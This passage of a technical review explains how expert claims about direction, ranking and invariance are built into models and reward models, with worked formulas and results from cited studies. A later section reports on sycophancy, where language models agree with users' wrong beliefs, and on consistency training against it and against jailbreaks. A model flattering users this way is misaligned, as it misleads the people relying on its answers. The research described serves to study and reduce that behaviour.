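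$$P(\text{low or middle}\mid 0)\ge P(\text{low or middle}\mid 1)\ge P(\text{low or middle}\mid 2)$$

The numbers satisfy all four inequalities, since 0.5 ≥ 0.3 ≥ 0.2 and 0.8 ≥ 0.7 ≥ 0.5. The probability of a middle grade can move in either direction, and here it rises and then falls.

Dominance is a stricter condition than a rising average. Suppose the last row were 0.35, 0 and 0.65. With the grades scored 0, 1 and 2, the second warning would raise the average from 1.0 to 1.3. But it would also raise the chance of a low grade from 0.30 to 0.35, so dominance would fail. A clinician who means only that warnings help on average is making a weaker claim than dominance.

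Under the all-else-equal reading, the inequalities apply separately to every combination of the other factors. Adding one yes-or-no factor turns four inequalities into eight, and adding ten turns them into 4,096.

### Models that cannot break the claim

The strictest method is to choose a model that can only represent functions obeying the claim. In a linear grader this takes one restriction per claim:

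$$g(x)=b+\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j\ge 0 \ \text{ for every factor that raises the grade}$$

A neural network needs the same restriction in every layer:

$$h_{i+1}=\sigma(W_i h_i+b_i), \qquad W_i\ge 0$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, a fixed curve that never falls. Raising an input to a layer never lowers the layer's outputs, so the same is true of the whole network. To keep the weights from going negative, developers often train unrestricted numbers and use their squares or absolute values as the weights. If a factor lowers the grade, they reverse its sign before feeding it in. Factors with no claim about their direction can go through an ordinary network first.

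This recipe fails with the most popular activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that combines ReLU with non-negative weights can only represent curves that never become less steep. If answers with no, one and two warnings deserve grades of 4, 7 and 8, the second warning adds less than the first, so the network can't fit those grades. Older monotone networks avoided the problem with S-shaped activation functions, but these make training slow and sensitive to the starting weights.

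Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$. They also designed a layer that needs no restriction on its weights. It splits the weights into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$:

$$\hat f(x)=W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b$$

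The second term never falls either, because it multiplies a falling function by negative weights.

Lattice models take a different approach. They store a grade at each corner of a grid and interpolate between the corners. With two factors scaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$g(x_1,x_2)=(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00}+x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10}+(1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01}+x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}$$

The grade never falls as $x_1$ rises if $\theta_{10}\ge\theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11}\ge\theta_{01}$. A single lattice over twenty factors would need about a million corners, so larger models combine many small lattices. Companies have used lattice models in production ranking systems, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), which extends monotone models to inputs that arrive over time.

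Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which sorts examples into groups and gives each group a value. When a tree splits answers by their number of warnings, the software accepts the split only if

$$v_{\text{fewer warnings}}\le v_{\text{more warnings}}$$

It also stops later splits on either side from crossing the midpoint between the two values. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (Odom and Natarajan, 2018) uses a softer version, in which direction claims are one of several kinds of advice that guide each new tree.

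Sartor and colleagues compared their network with other monotone models on five datasets. In predicting whether defendants would reoffend, their network was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a plain network with non-negative weights, 68.5% for boosted trees and 67.9% for a deep lattice network. The gap was larger on a heart disease dataset, where their network scored 94%, compared with 89% for the plain network and 86% for the lattice network. Every model was monotone, so the results don't show how much the direction claims helped.

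*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a network built from maximum and minimum operations and proves that it can approximate a broad class of monotone functions. Another option is to train an ordinary network and check afterwards whether it is monotone. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that this check is as hard as certifying robustness (proving that small changes to an input can't alter the result).

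A monotone model makes sense when the inputs are columns in a table, the claim is almost certain and someone needs a guarantee for every possible input. In credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, regulators require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

### Fitting under constraints

An analyst can also keep a familiar model and look for the best fit that obeys the claim. The simplest version is isotonic regression, which moves a set of estimates as little as possible to put them in the right order. For four groups of answers, with $n_i$ labels and an average grade of $\bar y_i$ in group $i$, it solves

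$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{4} n_i\,(f_i-\bar y_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_1\le f_2\le f_3\le f_4$$

Suppose clinicians have graded 30 answers:

| Correct warnings | Answers graded | Average grade | Fitted grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The fitted grades can be worked out by hand:

1. The averages rise from 5 to 6 but then fall to 3, which breaks the claim. Pooling the groups with one and two warnings gives (5 × 6 + 10 × 3) / 15 = 4.
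2. The pooled grade of 4 is below the 5 for answers without warnings, so the claim is still broken. Pooling all three groups gives (10 × 5 + 15 × 4) / 25 = 4.4.
3. The last group's 8 is above 4.4, so it stays as it was.

If the claim is true, the low grades for answers with two warnings were probably noise, and the fit has removed some of it, but if two warnings do make an answer worse, the fit has hidden a real effect. The result looks the same in both cases, so the analyst needs a separate test of the claim.

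The first two warnings also make no difference in the fit, because "never lowers" allows equality. Altendorf and colleagues thought it debatable whether data that contradict a claim should produce a flat line, so they added a margin $\varepsilon$, which requires $F_1(y)+\varepsilon\le F_2(y)$. The margin has to be small because a probability can fall by at most 1 in total. In a chain of four inequalities, the margin can't exceed 0.25.

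With several factors, some groups have no order between them. For example, an answer with a warning but poor prose might deserve a higher or lower grade than a well-written answer without one. Feelders and van der Gaag use an algorithm that handles such partial orders by averaging over sets of groups. The number of sets grows from 7,580 for five yes-or-no factors to about 7.8 million for six and 2.4 trillion for seven. Claims can also limit the estimates for groups with no data. In one of their examples, the constraints required the probability for an empty group to be between 0 and 0.4.

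One test of the method used data simulated from a small medical network about brain tumours. Adding the signs reduced the error, a standard measure of distance from the true distribution, from 0.215 to 0.189 with 20 cases, but only from 0.0043 to 0.0041 with 1,500. On a larger network about oesophageal cancer, the signs reduced the error by about 4% with 50 cases. The signs agreed with the networks that generated the data, so these results show the gain when every claim is true.

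For smooth curves, the analyst can constrain the slope. von Kurnatowski, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge*, fit a polynomial $g_w$ by solving

$$\min_w \sum_n \big(g_w(x_n)-y_n\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_j\,\frac{\partial g_w(x)}{\partial x_j}\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the working range}$$

where $s_j$ is +1 if factor $j$ raises the outcome and −1 if it lowers it. The range contains infinitely many points, so their program starts with a few. It fits the curve, finds the point where the slope breaks the claim most badly, adds a constraint there and fits again. It stops when no violation exceeds a small tolerance.

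Constrained fitting works well when the claim is trusted, the model is simple and there are only a few factors. The analyst can also compare the estimates with and without the constraint to see where the claim changed the result that the data alone would give.

### Penalties on violations

Constraints of this kind are hard to impose on a large neural network, so developers often add a penalty to the training loss instead:

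$$\sum_n \big(g(x_n)-f(x_n)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_m \max\big(0,\ g(x_m)-g(x_m^{+w})+\varepsilon\big)^2$$

This is Abu-Mostafa's error for a monotonicity hint with a weight $\lambda$ and an optional margin. The first sum runs over labelled answers and the second over answers that need no labels.

Suppose a clinician grades an answer 7 without a warning and 6 with it, contrary to the claim. With no margin and $\lambda$ at 10, the best compromise puts the model's two grades only 0.05 points apart. If 100 clinicians give the same pair of grades, the gap grows to 0.83, close to the one-point gap in the labels. With $k$ labels of each kind, the gap is $k/(k+2\lambda)$. Many programs average the label errors instead of summing them, so extra labels don't weaken the penalty and the developer has to lower $\lambda$ by hand.

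Developers usually apply penalties to examples from the training data, so the model may violate the claim on unfamiliar inputs, as Sartor and colleagues point out. This is a particular concern when a developer uses the model's grades to train a chatbot, since the chatbot may start producing answers unlike any the model has seen. Checking the penalty on the chatbot's new answers throughout training would help.

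A penalty can also enforce a hard constraint. Altendorf and colleagues did this by repeatedly raising the penalty's weight until the model satisfied every inequality. A moderate, fixed weight is a better choice when a claim is probably true but may have exceptions, or when the model is too large for the stricter methods.

### Priors that favour one sign

In a Bayesian model, the analyst can treat an expert's answer as one more piece of evidence. Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, assume that the expert gives the correct sign of a coefficient $w$ with probability $\pi$:

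$$\Pr(\text{expert says ``raises''}\mid w)=\begin{cases}\pi & \text{if } w\ge 0\\ 1-\pi & \text{if } w<0\end{cases}$$

If both signs were equally likely beforehand and $\pi$ is 0.9, the expert's answer makes a positive coefficient nine times as likely as a negative one. If the data then favour a negative sign by 20 to 1, the odds of a positive coefficient become 9 to 20, a probability of 31%. The expert's reliability determines how much the answer counts, so the modeller does not have to choose a penalty weight.

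This approach builds on *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, in which Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016) asked which factors were relevant or how large their coefficients were. Sundin and colleagues added questions about direction. They expected about 90% of the answers to be right, but let the model revise this figure from the data.

A prior is the natural choice when the analyst has used seed questions to estimate each respondent's accuracy and the model's coefficients have a clear meaning. Most neural networks do not meet the second condition.

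### Turning an ordering into inequalities

An ordering claim compares two effects, so in a linear model it becomes an inequality between weights. Let $e$ be 1 if an answer misses an emergency, $s$ be 1 if its prose is clumsy, and both be 0 otherwise. The claim that the emergency matters more is

$$g=b-w_e\,e-w_s\,s, \qquad w_e\ge w_s\ge 0$$

The developer can guarantee this by setting $w_s=u_1$ and $w_e=u_1+u_2$, then training $u_1$ and $u_2$ under the simpler rule that neither is negative. A longer ranking needs one more term for each additional fault. This allows ties, so a strict ranking also needs a margin between the weights.

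Many developers already state claims of this kind in rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often weighted, for grading an output. *RAR^2* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

$$S=\frac{1}{W}\sum_r w_r c_r, \qquad W=\sum_r \max(w_r,0)$$

Here $c_r$ is the answer's score on criterion $r$. Each weight's sign works as a direction claim, and the weights' relative sizes work as ordering claims.

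Weights in the right order don't guarantee effects in the right order. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a criterion's influence also depends on how far apart the judge model's scores are for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose emergencies have a weight of 5 and style has a weight of 3. If the judge's scores differ by 0.4 on emergencies and by 0.9 on style, the emergency moves the total by 2.0 and the style by 2.7. The inequality the developer needs is therefore

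$$w_e\,\Delta_e\ge w_s\,\Delta_s$$

where $\Delta$ is the typical difference in scores.

Small faults can also add up to outweigh a serious one. Suppose an answer loses 5 points for missing an emergency and 1 point for each of six possible style faults. A dangerous answer with no style faults loses 5 points and a safe answer with all six loses 6, so the dangerous answer scores higher even though the weights are in the right order. If the hospital means that no amount of good style can make up for a missed emergency, the weight for the emergency has to exceed the sum of all the style weights.

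*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) enforces this kind of priority with a gate. If an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more, its reward is zero. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum. Every answer that fails the gate gets the same reward, so training methods that learn by comparing several answers to the same question learn nothing when all of them fail. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a reward to rise with performance on the rubric and to differ whenever the answers differ in quality. A very large weight on emergencies would come closer to meeting both requirements than a gate would.

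A weighted sum also ignores connections between criteria. An answer might earn points for explaining its advice clearly even though the advice is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on, using rules that keep the direction of each dependence, and then adds up the points.

### An early test on five datasets

Altendorf and colleagues tested whether direction claims improve predictions when data are scarce. They used five public datasets:

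| Dataset | Cases | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 392 | Whether a car has high fuel economy |
| Haberman | 306 | Whether a patient survives after breast cancer surgery |
| Pima | 768 | Whether a person has diabetes |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 683 | Whether a tumour is malignant |
| Car | 1,728 | Whether a car is acceptable to a buyer |

The researchers acted as their own experts. Without looking at the data, they drew a Bayesian network for each dataset and put a sign on nearly every arrow, relying on common knowledge and earlier publications. For example, they claimed that heavier cars get fewer miles per gallon. They started with ten datasets but dropped five because some variables had 8 to 11 arrows pointing to them, which made fitting too difficult.

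They divided numerical factors into two, three or five categories, which gave 15 versions of the data. For each version they set aside a third of the cases for testing and drew training sets of 1 to 50 examples from the rest, with 50 repetitions for each size. They compared the signed networks, using margins of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with the same networks without signs. They also included two simpler models. One always predicts the most common outcome, and the other, naive Bayes, treats the factors as independent once the outcome is known.

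They reported improved accuracy, particularly with fewer than ten examples. On four of the datasets, the networks built from domain knowledge generally beat the simpler models when data were scarce. Much of that advantage came from the choice of arrows, since networks with and without signs often tied at the smallest sizes. One likely reason for the ties is that a table with no data starts out flat, and a flat table already satisfies "never lowers". A margin forces the probabilities apart even without data, and a margin of 0.1 did well on the tumour data when examples were few. But networks with a margin improved more slowly as the training sets grew.

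Without a margin, the signed networks matched or outperformed the unsigned ones at nearly every size. The researchers expected signs to help more when factors had more categories, because there are more probabilities to estimate. The fuel economy and tumour data somewhat supported this, as did the diabetes data at small sizes.

For the Haberman data, the researchers had assumed that survival becomes less likely with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and more likely with later years of operation. The simpler models performed best at every training size. When the researchers looked at the data afterwards, using two categories per factor, they found that survival was independent of each factor taken singly. Older patients, like younger ones, had a high chance of surviving. The researchers concluded that their assumptions about both the structure and the directions were clearly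 wrong.

The signs may not be the only reason the signed network did worse than the simpler models, because the unsigned network did too. The simpler models were also hard to beat, since 225 of the 306 patients survived and always predicting survival is right about 74% of the time. Still, the claims were plausible and came from careful people, and the fitting method gave no indication that they were wrong.

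### Later results with scarce data

The manufacturing study by von Kurnatowski and colleagues used even smaller datasets relative to the complexity of its models. The first came from 25 simulated experiments on the angle to which a laser bends a sheet of glass in a furnace. Experts expected the angle to increase with furnace temperature and the number of laser cycles. The second came from 60 real experiments on the hardness of pressed steel. Experts expected hardness to increase with furnace temperature and cooling time in the press, and to decrease with the delay before pressing.

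Imposing the directions during fitting gave a typical error of 0.66 degrees for the glass, compared with 1.25 when the researchers fitted an unconstrained model first and corrected its directions afterwards. For the steel, the errors were 10.1 and 28.8 hardness units. But these are errors on the data used for fitting, and the steel model had 210 coefficients for 60 experiments, so a close fit is weak evidence of good predictions. In some conditions the steel model also predicted that hardness would rise faster and faster with cooling time. The expert expected it to level off, but the researchers had not imposed that belief on the model.

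*Knowledge Intensive Learning of Credal Networks* (Mathur, Antonucci and Natarajan, 2024) measured performance on held-out data. A credal network gives a range for each probability and makes no prediction when the ranges for two outcomes overlap. The ranges are wide when there is little data, and direction claims narrow them by ruling out some values.

On the Pima diabetes data, the credal network without claims made no prediction for 46% of people and was correct for 80% of the rest. With claims, it made no prediction for only 12% and was correct for 73% of the rest. An ordinary Bayesian network, which always predicts, was correct for 68% of people. When each missing prediction earned half a point, the credal network with claims scored higher than the ordinary network on eight of 14 datasets, tied on one and scored lower on five, though many of the differences were small. It scored lower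 on the Haberman dataset, 0.70 against 0.745, using the same three claims as Altendorf and colleagues.

The method seems to narrow some ranges more than the claims justify. In one example, a small sample gives a range of 0.3 to 1 for the probability of diabetes in pregnancy among women who are both over 35 and overweight. Once the claims that age and weight raise the risk are added, the published range is 0.8 to 1. But probabilities of 0.5 for these women, 0.4 for women with one risk factor and 0.35 for women with neither would satisfy both claims and all the original ranges. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore come from ranges that are too narrow.

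Sundin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about claims that experts actually stated. They wanted to predict how strongly the cells of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would respond to 12 drugs, but they had data on 3,032 genetic features for only 51 patients. A senior researcher and a doctoral candidate went through 2,016 pairs of a drug and a feature and said whether the feature was relevant and, if so, in which direction.

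| Answer | Senior researcher | Doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, raises the response | 192 | 47 |
| Relevant, lowers the response | 14 | 34 |
| Relevant, direction unknown | 26 | 372 |
| Not relevant | 13 | 0 |
| Don't know | 1,771 | 1,563 |

The senior researcher's answers reduced the average squared error from 0.93 to 0.86, about 8%. When the model used only the information about relevance, not the directions, the error stayed at 0.93. The doctoral candidate gave far fewer directions, and the candidate's answers reduced the error only to 0.92.

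The text of the paper says that predictions improved for all 12 drugs, but its detailed results contradict this. With the senior researcher's answers, the squared error rose for two drugs and did not change for a third. It rose for four with the doctoral candidate's. Both experts had already seen the data, though they were asked to answer from general knowledge. The results on directions are encouraging, but two experts are too few to show how much a typical expert would help.

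The experts gave many "don't know" answers, so the choice of questions matters. Sundin and colleagues replayed the answers in different orders. Asking first about the pairs that the model predicted would be most informative achieved half of the total improvement with, on average, 23% as many questions as a random order.

### Directions in reward models

Training a model to prefer one answer over another does not guarantee that the preferred answer's own score will rise. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six versions of the language model Llama directly on preferences. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell after a training step, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

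Training a reward model on a preference can lower the preferred answer's score. Suppose a model with one feature scores an answer as $\theta$ times its number of paragraphs, and a person prefers a one-paragraph answer to one with two. Training lowers $\theta$, say by 0.1. The preferred answer's score falls by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.2, so the preferred answer gains 0.1 relative to the rejected one.

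Bareilles and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of losses including Bradley-Terry, adding a comparison never moves the gap between the two answers' scores in the wrong direction. The guarantee is local, since it assumes that training has reached a clear minimum of the loss and that the new comparison has very little weight. It doesn't cover either answer's score on its own.

A developer can turn a direction claim into artificial preferences by pairing each answer with a copy that has a warning added and marking the copy as the winner. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the copy's lead grows, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart, although the clinician said only that adding a warning never lowers the grade. The penalty on violations, without a margin, stops pushing once the rewards are equal, so it is closer to what the clinician said.

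*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that if each answer has a single hidden quality that determines its chance of meeting every criterion, the expected rubric reward rises with that quality. If training also shifts the distribution of quality upwards, in the sense of stochastic dominance, the expected reward doesn't fall. The assumption of a single quality is strong. A longer answer might include more warnings but have worse prose, and the theorem doesn't cover such trade-offs.

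### When the factor is a concept

A language model receives an answer as a sequence of words, with no separate input for "number of correct warnings". Making its input weights non-negative would therefore not impose the clinician's claim. The developer first has to connect the concept to something the model can use.

One way is to have a person or another model add warnings to answers, then penalize the grader when it violates the claim on the edited answers. This needs no change to the grader's design, but it enforces the claim only on those edits. If every added warning begins with "Call an ambulance if", the grader may learn to reward that phrase.

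A developer can also have a judge model score each concept separately and feed the scores into a small monotone model. The final grade then provably never falls when the judge's score for warnings rises and its other scores stay the same. This guarantee covers only the judge's scores, so the grade can still move the wrong way if the judge misses a warning or scores a false one as correct.

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, impose directions on concepts inside the model. A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers, and a linear probe is a simple formula that reads a concept from them. The researchers propose training probes on pairs of prompts in a known order, such as "The medication has side effects" and a version that says the side effects are severe. Let $h$ be the model's internal representation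 and $A$ the matrix of probes, so that $Ah$ gives a score for each concept. In each feed-forward layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in these models, they replace the usual calculation with

$$F(h)=h+A^{\dagger}g(Ah)$$

where $g$ is a small monotone network and $A^{\dagger}$ translates its output back into the internal representation. Because $AA^{\dagger}$ is the identity matrix, the concept scores after the layer are $Ah+g(Ah)$. If one text starts with scores at least as high as another's on every concept, it still has them after the layer.

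Cooper and colleagues built this constraint into T5-small (about 60 million parameters), and it summarized texts only marginally worse than before, so language models can tolerate the constraint, at least at that size. But the attention layers, which combine information from different words, remain unconstrained, so a concept's score can still fall between one feed-forward layer and the next. Cooper and colleagues state that the model as a whole need not be monotone. A probe can also measure the wrong concept. If the more severe prompts are usually longer, for example, the probe may partly measure length, and the constraint will then apply to length as well.

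Their main experiments measured summary quality and resistance to adversarial inputs. They did not test whether the model's output becomes more cautious when the input describes a greater danger, as a clinician's claim about direction would require.

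## Training a model on invariances

An invariance claim requires a grade to stay the same when a particular detail changes, whereas a direction claim only limits which way the grade can move. The clinician has said that the patient's name makes no difference to the correct grade. A developer can use this claim by replacing Maria with Elena throughout a stored question and answer, then training the grader to give both versions the same grade.

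### Four ways to write the loss

Suppose the clinician gave Maria's version an 8, and the grader gives it 8 but gives Elena's version only 6.

The simplest approach is data augmentation, which adds edited copies to the training set with the original's label. If $t_1,\dots,t_K$ are the edits, including one that changes nothing, the loss is

$$E_{\text{aug}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(g(t_k(x_n))-f(x_n)\big)^2$$

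The squared errors for Maria and Elena are 0 and 4, so the average is 2.

A consistency penalty compares the two outputs with each other, so it also works on answers that nobody has graded:

$$\sum_n \big(g(x_n)-f(x_n)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_m\big(g(x_m)-g(t(x_m))\big)^2$$

This is Abu-Mostafa's error for an invariance hint, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The pair adds $4\lambda$ to the loss. Raising Elena's grade to 8 would remove the penalty, but so would giving every answer a 5. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside any consistency objective.

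The developer can also build the invariance into the model by averaging its grades over all the edits:

$$\bar g(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G} g(t(x))$$

Both versions now get a 7, whatever the underlying grader does. The guarantee is exact if the edits form a group, meaning that every edit can be undone and two edits in a row amount to another edit in the set. Moving each name a fixed number of places around a circular list of 50 names meets this condition, but every grade then takes 50 runs of the model. Replacing all names with a placeholder gives the same guarantee in one run, provided the software finds every name.

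Augmentation and averaging are closely related. For squared error,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\big(g(t_k(x))-f(x)\big)^2=\big(\bar g(x)-f(x)\big)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\big(g(t_k(x))-\bar g(x)\big)^2$$

In the example, 2 = 1 + 1, where the first 1 is the error of the averaged grader and the second measures how much the grades differ between copies. Augmentation therefore includes a consistency penalty, but only for answers with labels.

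Reward models learn from comparisons, so there the developer can mark the two versions as a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 1.13 at a gap of 2. Unlike the ordinary preference loss, it pulls the scores together. For large gaps it rises roughly linearly, so a few badly mismatched pairs have less influence than they would under a squared penalty.

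### How much data a symmetry saves

An exact invariance can greatly reduce the number of labels a model needs. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves this for kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new case from its similarity to labelled cases. If the correct answer never changes under a group of $|G|$ edits, a kernel with the same invariance learns from $n$ labels as if it had

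$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{\nu}, \qquad \nu\to\frac{1}{|G|}$$

With 50 interchangeable names, 200 graded answers could be worth up to 10,000. This factor of 50 is a limit, and the gain can be much smaller when there are few graded answers. Under the paper's assumptions, no method can do better in the long run.

Some groups are enormous. If a grader reads a list of ten symptoms whose order doesn't matter, there are 3,628,800 ways to arrange them.

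*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) describes two ways an invariance can reduce the number of training examples a model needs. Invariance to a continuous change, such as rotating an image by any angle, can reduce the number of dimensions the model has to learn about. An invariance can also reduce the volume of meaningfully different cases. The 50 names provide only the second benefit, shrinking that volume to a fiftieth.

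A developer can't tell from these theorems how much a language model would gain. A model pretrained on a great deal of text probably treats most names alike before anyone trains it to grade, so it has less to gain. The theorems also assume that the invariance is exactly true.

### Tests that people write

A developer can use an invariance claim to test a model before training the model on that claim. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing such tests for language models. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test edits the input in a way that should leave the prediction unchanged. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the prediction in a particular way. The three types correspond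 to labels, invariance claims and direction claims.

In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier also found new bugs in it, despite having already tested it extensively. The study is early evidence that people can turn general claims into useful checks with a good tool. But the participants worked with language software for a living, and a clinician might find the task harder. Finding a bug also doesn't show that training on the same claim would fix it.

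In 2025, Wu and co-authors applied the idea to reward models with reWordBench. It makes 28 kinds of edit to the questions and answers in RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The edits include adding quotation marks, introducing typos, and translating the text into Spanish and back. None of them should change which answer is better. In one experiment, an ordinary reward model was right on 81% of the original pairs but only 60% of the edited ones.

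### Training against flattery

Language models tend to agree with what the user believes, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. It violates the invariance claim that a user's opinion about a factual question should not change the model's answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained five models on this claim, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each, in which the user favours a wrong answer. Their first method records the model's own answer $y$ to the plain question, then trains the model to give the same answer to the version with the opinion:

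$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{with opinion}})$$

Their second method works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. It penalizes the squared distance between the activations for the two versions, averaged over the model's layers and over the words that both versions share at the end:

$$\text{average}_{\,t,l}\ \big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{with opinion}})-h_{0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2$$

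Here $h_0$ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. To test whether matching activations could work, the researchers first copied a small model's activations directly from the plain version to the other. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying.

Both training methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. The first did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and raised them for two of the models. The researchers also expressed the same information as preferences, marking the answer to the plain question as better than the answer to the version with the opinion. This worked very well on the smallest model but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the form of supervision can matter even when the information is the same.

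In this work, people supplied one general claim, and software turned it into many training pairs. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a similar approach to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a disguised version and trains the model to refuse both.

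The model is trained on its own answer to the plain question, so if that answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more consistently. Africa and Mani (2026), cited by Pres and colleagues, found that consistency training can also amplify sycophancy in models built for controlled experiments.

### Crome: quality attributes and neutral pairs

A developer often doesn't know which irrelevant features a reward model has learned to reward. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the features that should matter. Their method, Crome, adds artificial comparisons to an ordinary set of preferences:

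1. For each question, a language model lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
2. The language model rewrites answers one attribute at a time. It improves an answer that lost its original comparison, or worsens one that won. The better version of each answer counts as the winner.
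3. The researchers take pairs of answers and attach an unrelated question. One pair about an English Renaissance comedy, for example, gets a question about computer cables. Neither answer is any use now, so the researchers label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.
5. They train the new reward model on the original and artificial pairs, using the preference loss for winners and the tie loss for neutral pairs, with equal weight.

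The rewritten answers in step 2 work like direction claims, because improving an attribute should raise the score. But a more accurate answer may also be longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length instead. The neutral pairs are meant to prevent this by teaching the model not to prefer the longer answer when both are irrelevant.

The results below come from the conference version, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026). RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers taken from other questions. All three reward models are based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from 2024, and were trained to compare two answers directly. The figures are the percentages of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

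| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| RewardBench pairs whose better answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| New pairs from the collection used for training | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

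Crome did slightly worse than the others on new pairs from the collection used for training, where features like length may still help to predict the better answer. It did better than the others when those features were unreliable, most clearly when the better answer was much shorter.

More training data alone doesn't explain Crome's lead over RRM. When the researchers gave RRM 50% more training examples, its average on RewardBench stayed at about 82.5. But the lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0 when the reward models scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

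Removing the neutral pairs had a mixed effect. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.4 points to 3.5 in this comparison, so the rewritten answers produced most of the gain. The loss was concentrated in difficult chat questions, where Crome went from 0.7 points ahead of RRM to 7.0 behind. On reWordBench, however, Crome's lead rose from 8.1 points to 9.2. The paper's text says that every type of neutral pair tested beat training without any, but its charts contradict this.

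Another type of neutral pair raised the lead on reWordBench to 12.5 points but left the lead on RewardBench at 3.4. To make these pairs, the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style, and the researchers labelled the rewrite and the better answer a tie. How the developer builds the ties seems to affect which irrelevant features a reward model learns to ignore.

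Crome provides little evidence about eliciting claims from people, because a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied the attributes and rewrote the answers. But its experiments show that the source of the claims matters. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, replaced Gemini, Crome's RewardBench average was 85.2, still higher than RRM's. Performance was significantly worse when the attributes were five surface features, including length and emoji. Clinicians might produce a better list than Gemini for medical answers, but the researchers didn't test lists written by people.

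### Separating relevant from irrelevant features automatically

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a list of attributes altogether. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits a language model's internal representation $h$ of an answer into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$. Only $z^c$ affects the reward. Simplified slightly, the training loss is

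$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(z^c)+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{info}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc})$$

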